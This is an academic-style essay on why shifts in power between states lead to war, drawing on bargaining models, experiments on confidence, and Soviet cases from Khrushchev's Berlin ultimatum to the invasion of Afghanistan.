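Fearon applies the argument to 1914. German leaders feared the growth of Russian military power, and Austrian leaders feared what a stronger Russia would do in the Balkans, where Slav nationalism threatened their empire. Russia might have gained by promising restraint there. But Austria would have had to accept a more aggressive Russian policy once Russia was stronger, so Russia would have been tempted to pursue one whatever it had promised. At the start of the July crisis, German leaders seem to have hoped that Russia would accept Austria's demands on Serbia.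 The case therefore supports the modest claim that fear of decline made them more willing to risk a war, rather than the stronger claim that it made them choose one. Levy argues that preventive motives alone are rarely enough to cause war.

The theory also suggests that a rising state can gain by giving away some of the sources of its new strength, because it may then escape attack. Fearon interprets the old European practice of "compensation" this way. A state that acquired territory was expected to let its rivals make matching gains. This is harder to do when growth comes from factories and schools, which a government cannot hand to a neighbour as it can a province.

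Bargaining can also fail because a concession may strengthen the state that receives it and let it demand more. In 1939 the Soviet Union demanded some small islands in the Gulf of Finland, which Stalin seems to have thought necessary for the defence of Leningrad. The Finns refused, partly because they expected him to use the islands to press for more, and the two countries went to war. Powell describes later work by Fearon, which found that a state would keep giving way as long as each small concession changed the military balance only slightly. Bargaining breaks down when one concession, such as a mountain pass, causes a jump in the other side's odds of winning a war. In Fearon's version, any jump could be enough if the states were patient. Powell finds that the jump must be fairly large if war destroys a fixed share of the benefits.

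Pre-emptive war, which a state starts because it thinks an attack is imminent, has the same structure. A state that holds back gives its rival the chance to strike first, which allows a sudden shift in power. Suppose that striking first raises a state's chance of winning by ten percentage points and being struck first lowers it by ten. Powell's formula then implies that no peaceful division can satisfy both sides if war would destroy less than a sixth of what is at stake. Fearon doubts that this logic often causes war by itself. Leaders in July 1914 held extreme views about the advantage of attacking, but he does not find even them reasoning that one side would always want to strike, whatever diplomats agreed.

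### How large and how fast must the shift be?

The answer depends heavily on the cost of war. When both states care almost as much about the future as about the present, Powell's condition becomes

Δ(1 − d) > d,

where Δ is the fall in the declining state's chance of winning and d is the share of the benefits that war destroys. If war destroys a tenth, a fall of just over 11 points rules out a bargain. If it destroys a fifth, the fall must exceed 25 points. If it destroys half or more, as a nuclear war might, no shift is large enough.

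The losses a state expects from war also depend on how it plans to fight. In *When Are Power Shifts Dangerous?*, Lee (2006) argues that a declining state is likely to go to war if it has a manoeuvre strategy, which seeks a quick decision through rapid movement. If it has an attrition strategy, which aims to wear the enemy down, he expects the shift to pass peacefully. He compares this explanation with three others across twelve power shifts among great powers between 1860 and 1945. His explanation fits the model well, because a government that expects a short war also expects smaller losses. But a government may choose a manoeuvre strategy because it has already decided to attack, and twelve cases are too few to show whether the strategy or the decision came first.

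Even when a bargain is possible, the states may fail to reach it. Powell's condition assumes that the rising state will later take only the minimum it would accept and leave the rest to the declining state. Fearon assumes that it will demand as much as the declining state will accept without fighting. Under Fearon's assumption, a declining state whose chance of winning falls only to 0.65 would get 5.5 from the next period onwards, the same as it could expect from fighting then. Peace would be worth at most 1 + 0.9 × 5.5 = 5.95 today, slightly less than the 6 it can get from war now, so even a five-point shift leads to war. Much of the danger therefore comes from how much the declining state expects the rising state to demand later.

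A common objection is that real economies do not overtake one another suddenly. *An Economic Theory of War* (Monteiro and Debs 2018) describes economic shifts large and rapid enough to cause preventive war as exceedingly rare. In the earlier example of economic growth, the challenger took 18 years to draw level, which gives little reason to expect a 24-point fall in the leader's military prospects within a year.

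Krainin (2015) answers that relatively slow shifts can also cause preventive war if they persist. In the worked example, suppose the declining state's chance of winning falls from 0.7 by 0.1 each period, and the rising state concedes everything until the fall ends. No single drop would rule out a bargain. If the fall stops after four periods, at 0.3, the declining state can get up to 6.06 from peace, just above the 6 it would get from war. If the fall continues for a fifth period, to 0.2, it can get at most 5.87 from peace, so it does best to fight at the start.

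Krainin adds that a power shift may cause war only after some delay. Suppose the sudden fall from 0.7 to 0.3 is two periods away instead of one. The declining state can take a concession worth 1 now and fight in the next period, which gives it up to 1 + 0.9 × 6 = 6.4, so it does better to wait. Years of peace during a rival's rise are therefore weak evidence that the rise is safe. This brings the bargaining model closer to the long transitions that Organski described, but makes the theory harder to test, because a researcher can always attribute the absence of war to delay.

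Many of the fastest shifts in power come from military programmes that a government chooses to begin, rather than from economic growth. In *Known Unknowns* (2014), Debs and Monteiro argued that such shifts should not lead to war if rivals can observe the investment, because a state that knows its rival would attack in response has no reason to start the programme. If the rival cannot observe it, the state may hope to finish its weapons in secret before the rival can stop it. The rival, suspecting this, may attack a state that is not arming at all. Their example is the American invasion of Iraq in 2003. If their argument is right, inspection is valuable to both sides, since a state that is not building weapons gains from being able to prove it.

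### Why would a rising state attack?

Bargaining may fail because of mistaken beliefs about strength, but the bargaining model also offers reasons that require no mistake. Fearon suggests that a rising state may fight to show that it is stronger than others realise. Any state can claim to be stronger, so rivals discount such claims. A victory is hard to dismiss, and might win the state better terms from everyone afterwards. This explanation makes most sense when the opponent is weak, because a rising state that fights the leader to prove its strength risks the future growth it wants recognised.

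Monteiro and Debs give an economic reason, which economists call a hold-up problem. They drop the assumption that the benefits are fixed. In their model, a challenger must invest to grow, but a dominant state controls access to resources and markets and can take part of what the challenger produces. Because the dominant state cannot credibly promise not to do so, the challenger expects to lose much of the return and invests too little, which leaves the two states together poorer than they could be.

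Suppose investing an amount I produces 4√I and costs I. A state that expects to keep all its output invests 4 and has a surplus of 4. In the model, the share a challenger can expect to keep depends on its chance of winning a war. If that share is a quarter, the challenger invests only 0.25, and the two states have a surplus of 1.75 to divide. If it is three-quarters, the challenger invests 2.25 and the surplus is 3.75. Peace therefore wastes the most surplus when the challenger is weak. If this waste exceeds the cost of war, the challenger may fight despite poor odds, because victory would let it grow freely.

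In this account, war comes before the challenger's rise, since a stronger challenger could win better terms without fighting. War is more likely when the challenger lacks a large sphere of influence and international institutions do little to restrain the dominant state. Monteiro and Debs suggest that open trade under bodies such as the World Trade Organization supports peace because membership gives a powerful state more to lose by singling out a weaker member.

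The main cases are Japan and Germany in 1941. Japan's economy grew from 15% of the size of the American economy in 1929 to 23% in 1940, and Germany's from 31% to 43% between 1929 and 1938. Both countries were rising but still much weaker than the United States when they went to war with it. Japan bought much of its oil from the United States, which cut off the supply after Japan moved into southern Indochina in July 1941 to get closer to the resources of South-East Asia. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor that December.

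The case shows how dependence on a rival can make peace look unattractive, but it is a weaker example of a rising state choosing war. Japan's rise is measured from 1929, just before the Depression hit American output especially hard, so part of it reflects the fall in American output. By late 1941, Japan also expected to decline if it kept the peace because of the embargo, so its decision could illustrate the ordinary preventive motive as well as the economic one. The United States imposed the embargo after years of Japanese conquest in China, so it was reacting to more than Japan's growth.

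In Monteiro and Debs's model, no bargain satisfies both states when peace is wasteful enough, and either may start the war. They show that war can make sense for a rising state while it is still weak, which the standard model rules out, but they don't show that rising states should usually be expected to start it.

### Why would fighting settle the problem?

Another objection is that if two states fight because neither can trust the other to keep its promises, they should distrust a peace treaty for the same reason. Total victory would solve this problem by eliminating one of the parties, but Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007), in *The Armed Peace*, find that 67 of the 104 interstate wars they count from 1816 to 1991 (64%) ended short of total victory. If states can make peace while the commitment problem remains, it is hard to see how that problem caused the war.

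Leventoğlu and Slantchev model war as a series of battles, with a chance to negotiate before each one. A peace holds only if neither side would gain by breaking it with a surprise attack. At first there is a lot to seize, so a surprise attack is tempting. Each side could deter the other by threatening a long war, but the threat is hard to believe because both would want to settle early. Every battle destroys some of their resources, until so little is left to seize that a surprise attack is no longer worth the risk of more fighting, and a settlement can last. By then both states may be worse off than if they had given up the disputed prize at the beginning.

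This explains why exhausted armies can sign agreements that fresh ones could not. The explanation applies less easily to a rising state, because the shift in power in the model comes from surprise attack rather than economic growth. Leventoğlu and Slantchev expect their result to carry over, since Powell showed that the two problems have the same structure. But destroying a country's present resources may only postpone its growth. Germany lost the First World War and gave up territory and most of its army, yet within twenty years it was again strong enough to challenge its neighbours. A settlement meant to end a preventive war has to deal with the loser's capacity to recover, much of which may survive the fighting.

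Powell describes another motive for war, one that doesn't require a shift in power. Arming to deter a rival costs money in every period, and a state may decide that one attempt to eliminate the threat is cheaper than paying for deterrence indefinitely. This motive makes the end of a war easier to understand, because the winner can then spend less on its army.

He also relaxes the assumption that each state acts as a single actor. A faction in power may prefer war if victory would improve its chances of staying in office, even when both countries as a whole would do better under the existing division. The rival faction could promise to share power after a peaceful settlement, but nobody can enforce that promise. A shift of power inside one country can then lead to war even if the balance between the two states stays the same. A study that measures only national output or armies would miss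 this cause.

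## Why would believing it is strong make a state take more risks?

In the bargaining model, a rising state has good reason to wait, so something else must explain any risks it takes while still rising. One possible explanation is what its leaders believe about their country's strength. That belief could make them bolder in four ways, only some of which require anyone to be mistaken.

| What the leaders believe | How it could lead to war | Must somebody be wrong? |
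|---|---|---|
| "We would probably win" | They demand more than the rival will concede | Usually, though it may be the rival |
| "We can now get more" | They take up claims they had left alone | No |
| "We deserve a higher rank" | They accept danger to win recognition | No |
| "The rival won't respond strongly" | They make moves that once looked too dangerous | Only if the rival does respond strongly |

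### Optimism about victory

The historian Geoffrey Blainey argued in *The Causes of War* (1973) that wars usually begin when two governments disagree about their relative strength, and end when fighting has brought them to agree. Just before a war, both sides tend to expect success, and often a quick one. Leaders base this optimism on troop numbers, but also on who will help them, how united each country is, how its economy is doing and how their last war went.

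Suppose two states dispute something worth 1, each has an even chance of winning a war, and each would lose 0.05 by fighting, whoever wins. If both know this, any division that gives the rising state between 0.45 and 0.55 is better for both than war. Now suppose the rising state's leaders put their chance of winning at 0.65. They will demand at least 0.65 − 0.05 = 0.60. The rival still thinks the odds are even, so it will concede at most 0.50 + 0.05 = 0.55, and no division will satisfy both.

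More generally, no bargain exists when

p<sub>rising</sub> + p<sub>rival</sub> > 1 + c<sub>rising</sub> + c<sub>rival</sub>,

where each p is a state's estimate of its own chance of winning and each c is its cost of war. In the example, the estimates add up to 1.15 and the right side is 1.10. An overestimate of less than ten points would have left room for a deal. So would a more expensive war: at a cost of 0.10 each, the rising state would settle for 0.55 and its rival would concede up to 0.60. If the rival shared the rising state's inflated estimate, it would give up more than it needed to, but there would be no war.

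The result is the same if the rising state is right about its strength. Its chance of winning may really be 0.65, while the rival relies on outdated information about the rising state's forces. This problem especially affects rising states because other governments may be slow to notice how much they have grown.

Fearon objects that two rational governments with the same information should reach the same estimate, so a lasting disagreement requires either private information or faulty reasoning. A rival's willingness to fight also suggests that it may know something its opponent doesn't, and leaders who stay optimistic must be discounting that warning. Blainey's evidence is also limited because he studied wars, and optimism before a war is easy to find afterwards, especially on the losing side. Showing that optimism causes war would also require showing that leaders were less optimistic in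 crises that ended peacefully.

Two states may be most likely to disagree when they are about equally strong. Reed (2003), in *Information, Power, and War*, used a bargaining game and statistical tests to conclude that states are most uncertain about each other near parity, which makes armed disputes more likely. One possible reason is that the same misjudgment changes a state's estimated chance of winning more when the two sides are equal. Suppose that chance equals the state's share of their combined strength. Underestimating its rival by a sixth then raises its estimated chance of winning by almost five percentage points if the two are equal, but by less than two if it is ten times as strong.

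This would make parity dangerous, as Organski claimed, even without a grievance. The explanation fits less well with Houweling and Siccama's finding that equal pairs of great powers fought about as often as unequal ones unless one overtook the other. Reed examined militarised conflict, which includes many clashes short of war, so uncertainty may lead to more disputes near parity without making full-scale wars more common.

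### Larger aims and tolerance for risk

A state may seek more as it grows stronger even if it judges its strength correctly. In Gilpin's account, a stronger state gives up less for each further gain, so it seeks more of them. These larger demands need not cause a war, because a rival that agrees about each side's chances of winning may prefer to concede.

Kim and Morrow modelled when believing it is strong would not make a state take more risks. In their model, a rising state overtakes a declining one between time −1 and time 1, and the two are equally powerful at time 0. The rising state can challenge the existing division at any moment. If the declining state resists, a war fixes a new division for the rest of the period. If it submits, it avoids war but gives up what it would have expected to lose in one, and gives up more as it weakens. It therefore resists as long as securing a division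 at the current odds is worth a war.

*War and Power*, a set of university lecture notes, works through the algebra. A declining state that is neutral towards risk stops resisting at

t = 1 − √(12C/γ),

where C is the cost of war and γ is the speed of the shift in power. If γ is 0.8 and C is 0.05, it gives way at about 0.13, soon after the rising state has drawn level. If the cost is 0.1, it gives way at about −0.22, while it is still the stronger side.

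The rising state can also work out this date. If it waits until then, it can obtain concessions without a war, so it fights earlier only if its existing share of the disputed good is small enough. For example, with γ at 0.8 and a loss of 0.05 to each side from fighting, a risk-neutral rising state that holds a fifth of the good does better to wait, while one that holds a tenth does better to fight at the start of the transition, when it is weakest.

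Whether a rising state fights depends partly on its attitude to risk. A risk-averse government prefers a certain outcome to an even gamble between something better and something equally worse, while a risk-acceptant one prefers the gamble. Kim and Morrow find that, over the range of values they consider typical, a rising state is more willing to fight if it is risk-acceptant or dissatisfied, if its losses in a war would be small, and if it is growing slowly, because a fast-growing state has more to gain by waiting.

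In this model, both governments can know the odds exactly and still fight. Confidence in the country's strength would matter only if it also made leaders more willing to gamble. The model's conclusions about the declining state are less secure because they depend on the formula for how a state values outcomes. *War and Power* shows that a more risk-averse declining state generally resists for longer under Kim and Morrow's formula, but generally gives way sooner under another that seems just as reasonable. The effects of cost and speed hold under both formulas.

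### Status

A government may also want its country's rank to match its power. Lebow calls this motive "standing" and finds it in 62 of the 94 wars he lists, compared with 18 or 19 for security. In his theory, leaders and citizens draw self-esteem from their country's position. For centuries, victory in war was the main way to win recognition as a great power. Honour also comes from facing danger, so a risk that would deter a government weighing gains against losses can be part of the appeal for one seeking standing.

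A state can take these risks without misjudging the odds, but Lebow thinks misjudgment is more likely when its leaders feel slighted. He argues that they become angry and then dismiss both the risks and the people who warn them.

His figures give only limited support to the idea that rising states are unusually warlike. He groups them with dominant powers as the most aggressive states, but dividing his counts by the years that states spent in each category gives the two groups different rates.

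| Category | Wars started | Years in category | Wars started per 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominant powers | 24 | 247 | 9.7 |
| Rising powers | 29 | 643 | 4.5 |
| Other great powers | 49 | 1,259 | 3.9 |

Rising powers started wars only slightly more often than established great powers, while dominant powers started them more than twice as often. Elsewhere in the article, Lebow attributes only 16 wars to rising powers, which would lower their rate to 2.5, below that of the established powers.

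The high rate for dominant powers may be better evidence about belief, because Lebow classifies a state as dominant if people at the time saw it that way, whatever its resources. By his own measure of GDP multiplied by population, Russia was the leading power for most of the period when contemporaries saw France and then Britain as the leader. But states often gained a reputation for strength by winning wars, so the fighting may have produced the reputation. The count of motives also depends on Lebow's reading alone. He was arguing that standing matters, although he reports that he favoured other motives where he could.

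### Less fear of the response

Leaders who believe their country is strong may expect a rival to back down or the rival's allies to stay out, or they may think their own defences will limit the damage. These beliefs can be correct and still narrow the range of possible bargains. In the earlier example with even odds, suppose new defences cut the damage a war would do to the rising state from 0.05 to 0.01. The least that state will accept then rises from 0.45 to 0.49.

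Misjudging how other states will respond is more dangerous than misjudging the first opponent's strength. Lebow identifies nine wars since 1648 that drew in most of the great powers. In six of them, the states that started the fighting expected a short war against a weaker opponent and failed to foresee who would join in. The initiators won only one of the nine, the War of the Austrian Succession. A more accurate estimate of the first opponent's army would not have saved most of the other initiators, because their worst error was misjudging what third parties would do.

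### Experiments on confidence and aggression

Historical cases rarely show whether confidence caused a decision or accompanied it. In 2006, the political scientist Dominic Johnson and his colleagues published an experiment in which about 200 volunteers played the leaders of rival countries in computer wargames. Men, but not women, overestimated their chances of success. More overconfident players were more likely to attack.

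Players in a competitive game may simply want to win, so Johnson, McDermott and colleagues used a less game-like setting in *Dead Certain* (2012). They asked 130 men, mostly students at the University of California, Santa Barbara, to respond as American president to a hijacked airliner, a Taliban resurgence in Afghanistan and a possible coup in Latin America. In each case, the men chose between a concession, negotiation and military action, and rated from 0 to 10 how likely their choice was to succeed. More confident men chose more aggressive policies overall.

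The experiment measured confidence rather than overconfidence, since nobody can say what would have worked in an imaginary crisis. It also did not establish whether the men's confidence came before their choice of force. They rated the option they had just chosen, so choosing force may have made them confident, or force may have looked more decisive to them than talks.

Johnson and the political scientist Dominic Tierney argue that confidence can follow the decision. In *The Rubicon Theory of War* (2011), they borrow a distinction from laboratory psychology. People who are still choosing a goal are in a deliberative mindset and weigh the options fairly evenly. Once they feel committed, they move into an implemental mindset, in which they concentrate on carrying out the plan, pay less attention to unwelcome information and overrate their control over events. Johnson and Tierney think leaders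 make this shift when they come to see war as imminent, even if they have not chosen it.

If so, a bargain could disappear in the last days of a crisis without any change in military strength. In the earlier example, it would disappear if each side's estimate of its own chance of winning rose from 0.50 to 0.56. The theory could explain why governments that are nervous about a rival in peacetime become confident just before they fight it. But it is hard to test on historical records, because officials who expect a war have good reason to sound more confident than they are.

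Psychologists have also tried to make people feel powerful and then observed what they do. Anderson and Galinsky (2006) report five studies in *Power, Optimism, and Risk-Taking*. People who generally felt powerful, and people the researchers had led to feel powerful, judged risks more optimistically. Those led to feel powerful were also more inclined to have unprotected sex, and negotiators who felt powerful took the risk of revealing their interests to the other side.

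Powerful people took more risks because they saw less danger, not because they had more faith in their own abilities. This is closer to Blainey's optimism than to the taste for gambling in Kim and Morrow's model. The effect was weaker when the powerful felt responsible for others. One of the five studies used cues that participants did not consciously notice, a technique whose results other researchers have often failed to reproduce.

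People who feel powerful also seem to take more risks with money. *The effect of state and trait power on financial risk-taking* (Sekścińska, Rudzinska-Wojciechowska and Jaworska, 2022) reports three studies. In the first, with 328 participants, people who felt more powerful tended to be more optimistic, which was linked to seeing less financial risk and making riskier choices. That study only measured these traits, so it cannot show that feeling powerful caused the other differences.

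Caleb Pomeroy has extended this research from personal power to the power of states. In an experiment in China, reported in the supplementary appendix to his *The Damocles Delusion* (2024), 879 respondents imagined leading either a strong or a weak country whose neighbour was acquiring nuclear weapons. Those leading the strong country saw the neighbour as more threatening and were more willing to support a preventive attack. In a separate American experiment, people who imagined a rising country perceived more threat than those who imagined a declining one. Pomeroy's explanation is that people who feel powerful rely more on gut feeling and existing suspicions because they have less need to pay attention to others.

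Leaders who believe their state is strong may therefore worry more about a rival's intentions but less about what it can do to them, which would be more dangerous than simple boldness. The evidence is mixed, however, as an earlier experiment by Rousseau and Garcia-Retamero found that people who believed their side was stronger saw less military threat.

### From individuals to governments

A press release on Newswise extended Anderson and Galinsky's findings to heads of state, though the subjects were students. A student who chooses an air strike on a questionnaire loses nothing if it fails, while a head of government could lose a political career. Heads of government also have advisers and intelligence reports, and may feel the sense of responsibility that weakened the effect in the laboratory.

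Some evidence comes from a 1978 study by Etheredge, cited by Johnson and colleagues, of senior State Department officials' views on 49 American foreign policy crises between 1898 and 1968. Officials who behaved more dominantly towards subordinates and family were more likely to favour threatening or using force, and this trait alone predicted their preferences with more than 75% accuracy. Professional experience evidently had not removed the influence of personality, but a domineering temperament is different from a belief that one's country is strong.

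Pomeroy's work deals more directly with that belief. In a 2020 survey of Russian elites, those who thought Russian power was growing were more likely to see the United States, Ukraine and NATO as threats. American diplomatic documents from the Cold War show a similar link between expressions of American power and perceptions of threat. *Hawks Become Us* adds five surveys in the United States, China and Russia, in which people who felt their state was strong held more hawkish views. These are correlations, and nationalism could explain much of them, since nationalists are likely to believe both that their country is strong and that foreigners are hostile.

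Organisations can correct a leader's optimism or make it worse. Lebow describes leaders who committed themselves to a risky policy and then asked subordinates and intelligence agencies for reassurance. Johnson, Weidmann and Cederman (2011), in *Fortune Favours the Bold*, suggest that groups and states may magnify individual bias. They also argue that overconfidence can be an advantage. In their computer simulation of rival states, overconfident states attacked more often and seized opportunities that states with an accurate view of the odds passed up. Governments might then have little reason to correct their overconfidence, though a simulation can show only that this is possible.

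The experiments make it plausible that feeling strong changes how leaders see danger. They do not show how large the effect is inside a government, and researchers cannot randomly assign national power to real governments to measure it.

### When strength makes a state patient

In *Over the Horizon* (2017), the political scientist David Edelstein explains relations between rising and declining powers by how far ahead their leaders look. A rising state usually takes the long view and prefers to avoid confrontation while it grows. The leaders of a declining state often take a shorter view, valuing the present gains from trade and cooperation. They are also unsure what the rising state will eventually want, so they too put off confrontation. Cooperation can last until something makes the declining state's leaders focus on the long-term danger.

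A rising state benefits from seeming harmless in this period because this reduces the declining state's motive for a preventive attack. However, a rising state with hostile aims has the same reason to seem harmless as one with modest aims.

Joshua Shifrinson, another political scientist, argues in *Rising Titans, Falling Giants* (2018) that rising states do not always try to weaken a declining power. They tend to support it if it could be a useful partner against other great powers. If it has little value as a partner, they prey on it, more aggressively when its military position is weak than when it can still defend itself well. In Shifrinson's account, rising states adjust their behaviour to what the other side can offer or do, which leaves less room for overconfidence than Blainey's argument does. The account also implies that their restraint may end when the declining state is no longer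 useful and can no longer defend itself.

Patience also depends on expecting further growth. Doran argues in *Confronting the Principles of the Power Cycle* that the most dangerous moments come when a state's expectations about its future power suddenly prove wrong. His theory tracks each leading state's share of the group's total power. That share rises while the state grows faster than the group as a whole, but the rise eventually slows and the share peaks, even if no country's growth rate changes.

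Suppose three states begin with 80%, 15% and 5% of total power, and their power grows at 2%, 4% and 6% a year. The middle state's share rises at first because the slow-growing leader holds most of the total. As the fastest-growing state becomes large, the average growth rate rises above 4%, and the middle state's share starts to fall after about 73 years, even though its own power keeps growing. If its leaders in year 40 had extended the previous twenty years' trend, their forecasts would have been badly wrong.

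| Year | Share the leaders expected | Actual share |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 28.4% | 27.0% |
| 80 | 32.8% | 27.3% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 25.0% |

Doran calls the turning points that Houweling and Siccama tested "critical points". Straight-line forecasts fail there, and he expects anxiety and overreaction. The shock is greater if the state has put off claiming a larger role in world affairs, or if others have refused it one. In his reading, Germany could tolerate a role smaller than its power as long as it expected to keep rising. Its share of power peaked in the decade before 1914, and it could then no longer expect to do better by waiting.

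In power cycle theory, a state holds back while it believes it will be strong in the future and becomes dangerous when it loses that belief. Doran and Parsons (1980), in *War and the Cycle of Relative Power*, found support for the theory among nine major powers between 1816 and 1975. The wars these states started at critical points tended to be more extensive in duration, intensity and magnitude.

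However, the theory depends on leaders noticing changes that are hard to detect. When growth in a state's share begins to slow, the yearly figures barely change, and Doran accepts that nobody can predict a turning point. He replies that leaders soon discover their prospects have changed, but he does not say how soon, which makes it difficult to match a turning point to a particular decision. Doran also counts nine critical points among the great powers in the twenty years after 1885, when no general war broke out.

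## What have states done after gaining strength, or thinking they had?

Rocket launches and nuclear tests have exact dates, unlike the turning points in Doran's theory, so historians can compare what leaders did before and after them. Archives sometimes also preserve what leaders said in private, which matters because public boasts may be bluffs.

### Khrushchev's missile diplomacy

The Soviet Union tested its first intercontinental ballistic missile in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first satellite, that October. On 27 November 1958 Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, gave the United States, Britain and France, which all kept troops in West Berlin, six months to make progress on a German peace treaty and on turning West Berlin into a demilitarised "free city". Otherwise, he said, he would sign a separate treaty with communist East Germany and give it control of the routes into West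 Berlin.

In *Khrushchev's November 1958 Berlin Ultimatum*, Selvage translates Polish minutes in which Khrushchev explained his Berlin plan to Poland's leader, Władysław Gomułka, on 10 November. Khrushchev said that five years earlier the Soviet Union had no hydrogen bomb and could not reach America, but now "the balance of forces is different". He said Soviet missiles could hit the United States, and a few bombs would be enough for West Germany, Britain and France. When a Polish minister said the policy was right as long as it didn't cause a war, Khrushchev answered that it wouldn't, as he expected only a blockade.

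Few leaders are on record linking a new policy so directly to a change in strength. But Khrushchev was reassuring an ally whom the plan had reportedly shocked, so he had reason to sound confident. According to the minutes, he also aimed to win Western recognition of East Germany and to set himself apart from defeated rivals who, he said, would have given the country up.

Khrushchev's faith in nuclear threats predated Sputnik. In November 1956 the Soviet Union threatened Britain and France over their attack on Egypt, and he believed the threats had been crucial in making them back down. American financial pressure on Britain probably mattered more. If so, he drew his confidence in threats from a success that was mostly due to the United States.

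*Khrushchev and the Berlin Crisis (1958-1962)* (Zubok, 1993) uses Soviet archives to show that Khrushchev had many other concerns. West Germany was rearming and seemed to want nuclear weapons, while skilled workers were leaving East Germany through Berlin. China had just started a crisis over islands held by Taiwan, and after restraining the Chinese, Khrushchev needed to look firm elsewhere. On 24 October 1958, less than three weeks before he reassured Gomułka, he told the American columnist Walter Lippmann that the situation resembled the eve of the Second World War. On this evidence, Khrushchev put pressure on Berlin because he feared West Germany, and Soviet missiles made doing so look safe.

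Khrushchev also tried to limit the risk. Soon after the ultimatum, a Soviet intelligence officer passed Vice-President Richard Nixon a note saying there would be no war over Berlin. Khrushchev let the deadline lapse in 1959 while he sought a deal with President Eisenhower in person. Zubok calls the ultimatum "ninety percent improvisation", since the foreign ministry drafted the proposed treaties only a month later.

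Khrushchev's confidence and risk-taking rose together most clearly in 1961. Lippmann saw him again that April, after a successful test of an advanced ICBM and days before Yuri Gagarin became the first person in space, and found him more confident than ever. Khrushchev told him that no Western statesman was stupid enough to start a war over Berlin. In June, Khrushchev met the new president, John F. Kennedy, in Vienna, spoke repeatedly of war and renewed the ultimatum. Other causes were also at work, as the flow of refugees had become acute and Kennedy looked weak after failing to support a US-sponsored invasion of Cuba.

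The Soviet missile lead was largely a bluff. The U.S. State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61* (1961) sharply reduced American agencies' estimate of how many Soviet launchers could fire at the United States.

| Estimate of Soviet ICBM launchers | Mid- to late 1961 | Mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier American projection, from about 1960 | 140–200 | – |
| American agencies, September 1961 | 10–25 | 75–125 |
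| Dissent by US Air Force intelligence | About 50 | About 250 |

The agencies also counted 250 to 300 launchers for shorter-range missiles, most of them within range of Europe. Khrushchev's claims about what he could do to America's allies were therefore accurate, but he was misleading about the threat to America itself. He was in a position to know how few ICBMs he had, so he can hardly have thought that the Soviet Union was ahead. He was confident because he believed Western governments would not risk testing his claims.

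The head of Air Force intelligence gave a higher figure partly because he thought aggressive Soviet foreign policy pointed to a substantial missile force. If observers infer strength from boldness, a weak state has a reason to act boldly.

On 25 July 1961 Kennedy announced military preparations and made clear that unilateral Soviet action against West Berlin would mean war. Khrushchev had assumed that rational people controlled American policy, but he now told allied leaders that the United States was "barely governed" and might start a war. Zubok thinks the danger of an accidental war worried Khrushchev more than the nuclear balance did. On 13 August East Germany began to seal the border inside Berlin, which stopped the refugees without affecting Western rights in West Berlin. Khrushchev gave up his deadline in October.

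Khrushchev's caution didn't last. In 1962 he secretly sent nuclear missiles to Cuba, after American officials had publicly revealed how few ICBMs he had. In his memoirs he wrote that he wanted to protect Cuba from invasion and to even up the balance of power. A leader with enough ICBMs would have had less need to place shorter-range missiles near Florida, so the deployment looks more like an attempt to make up for weakness than a result of feeling strong.

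Confidence still played a part, because the plan required shipping the missiles across an ocean and setting them up unseen. The Wilson Center's *Blundering on the Brink* presents files that Russia declassified in 2022 and quotes the historians Sergey Radchenko and Vladislav Zubok, who call the operation a "remarkably poorly thought-through gamble". A review for ISSF, a forum for historians of international security, repeats the finding that no Soviet document links the missiles to Berlin, though some historians have suggested that Khrushchev wanted them as leverage there.

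Radchenko also argues that Khrushchev wanted recognition. According to a summary by The Moscow Times (2025), nuclear weapons offered him a shortcut to superpower status despite a backward economy. One reviewer in *The Soviet Search for Recognition as a Superpower* (Pomar, Stoner and colleagues) objects that Radchenko focuses on leaders' personalities and neglects ideology, economics and domestic politics. Radchenko also finds the same desire for recognition in Soviet leaders from Stalin to Brezhnev, so it cannot by itself explain why the risks rose in 1958 and fell after 1962.

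### The "correlation of forces"

Soviet officials called the overall balance between the socialist and capitalist worlds the "correlation of forces", which included economies, alliances and political movements as well as weapons. After removing Khrushchev in 1964, Leonid Brezhnev and his colleagues came to believe this balance was moving in their favour. According to Riddle's *The persistent importance of an old Cold War concept*, by 1969 they felt they had caught up enough to declare "strategic equilibrium". In the 1970s they watched Western growth stall, prices rise and the United States lose the war in Vietnam.

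Khrushchev's successors had the military strength that he had only claimed. By the end of the 1960s the Soviet Union had about as many ICBMs as the United States, and it was acquiring the ships and aircraft to act far from home. In the early 1970s senior officers, including the defence minister Andrei Grechko, began writing about a "liberating mission" for Soviet forces abroad. From 1975 the Soviet Union armed and transported Cuban troops who fought in Angola and then in Ethiopia, and in December 1979 it invaded Afghanistan.

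The American strategist Edward Luttwak argued in the Commentary article *After Afghanistan, What?* that nuclear strength had provided cover for all this. The timing supports his argument, since the officers' statements came before the interventions. But parity arrived about six years before the intervention in Angola, which had more immediate causes. Portugal's empire collapsed in 1974–75 and left Angola's armed factions to fight for power. Cuba sent its first combat troops largely on its own initiative, and the US Congress, wary after Vietnam, cut off covert aid to the other side.

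Strength also encouraged the Soviet Union to make agreements. William Tompson, a specialist in Soviet politics, attributes both détente with the United States and the spread of Soviet influence in the developing world to the changed military balance. Brezhnev signed arms-control treaties with the United States and sent weapons to Africa in the same decade. He risked much less in Angola and Ethiopia than Khrushchev had in Berlin, because the United States had no troops in either country and no commitment to defend them.

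It is hard to know how confident the Soviet leaders really were, because praising the correlation of forces was a way of praising their own record. An account from the Hoover Institution describes Politburo members who constantly watched American moves and worried about keeping parity, while their propaganda claimed that the West would hardly dare to attack. There are no minutes on Angola equivalent to those of Khrushchev speaking to Gomułka.

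Afghanistan allows a closer comparison, because the Politburo, the top Soviet leadership, twice considered sending troops there within a year. In March 1979 the Afghan president, Nur Muhammad Taraki, asked for help against a rebellion. In a Politburo record translated in the Bukovsky Archive's *Afghanistan*, one speaker warned that losing the country would be "a sharp setback" to Soviet policy. The leaders discussed the dangers of intervention at length and refused to send troops, but nine months later they sent about 80,000.

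The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan mainly because its leaders feared losing an ally. Hafizullah Amin had overthrown Taraki and had him killed, and Soviet leaders suspected that Amin might turn to the United States. They also had less to lose in relations with the West, which were already deteriorating. Their general view of Soviet strength can hardly have changed enough in nine months to explain the reversal.

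Confidence may help explain why Soviet leaders expected the invasion of Afghanistan to do them so little harm. Time's *The Soviets* describes it as the first time since 1945 that the Soviet army had imposed Moscow's will on a country outside its existing sphere of control, and reports that the Politburo underestimated the Western reaction. The United States restricted trade and, along with more than 30 other countries, boycotted the 1980 Moscow Olympics. Lebow found the same kind of misjudgment behind most of the general wars he studied.

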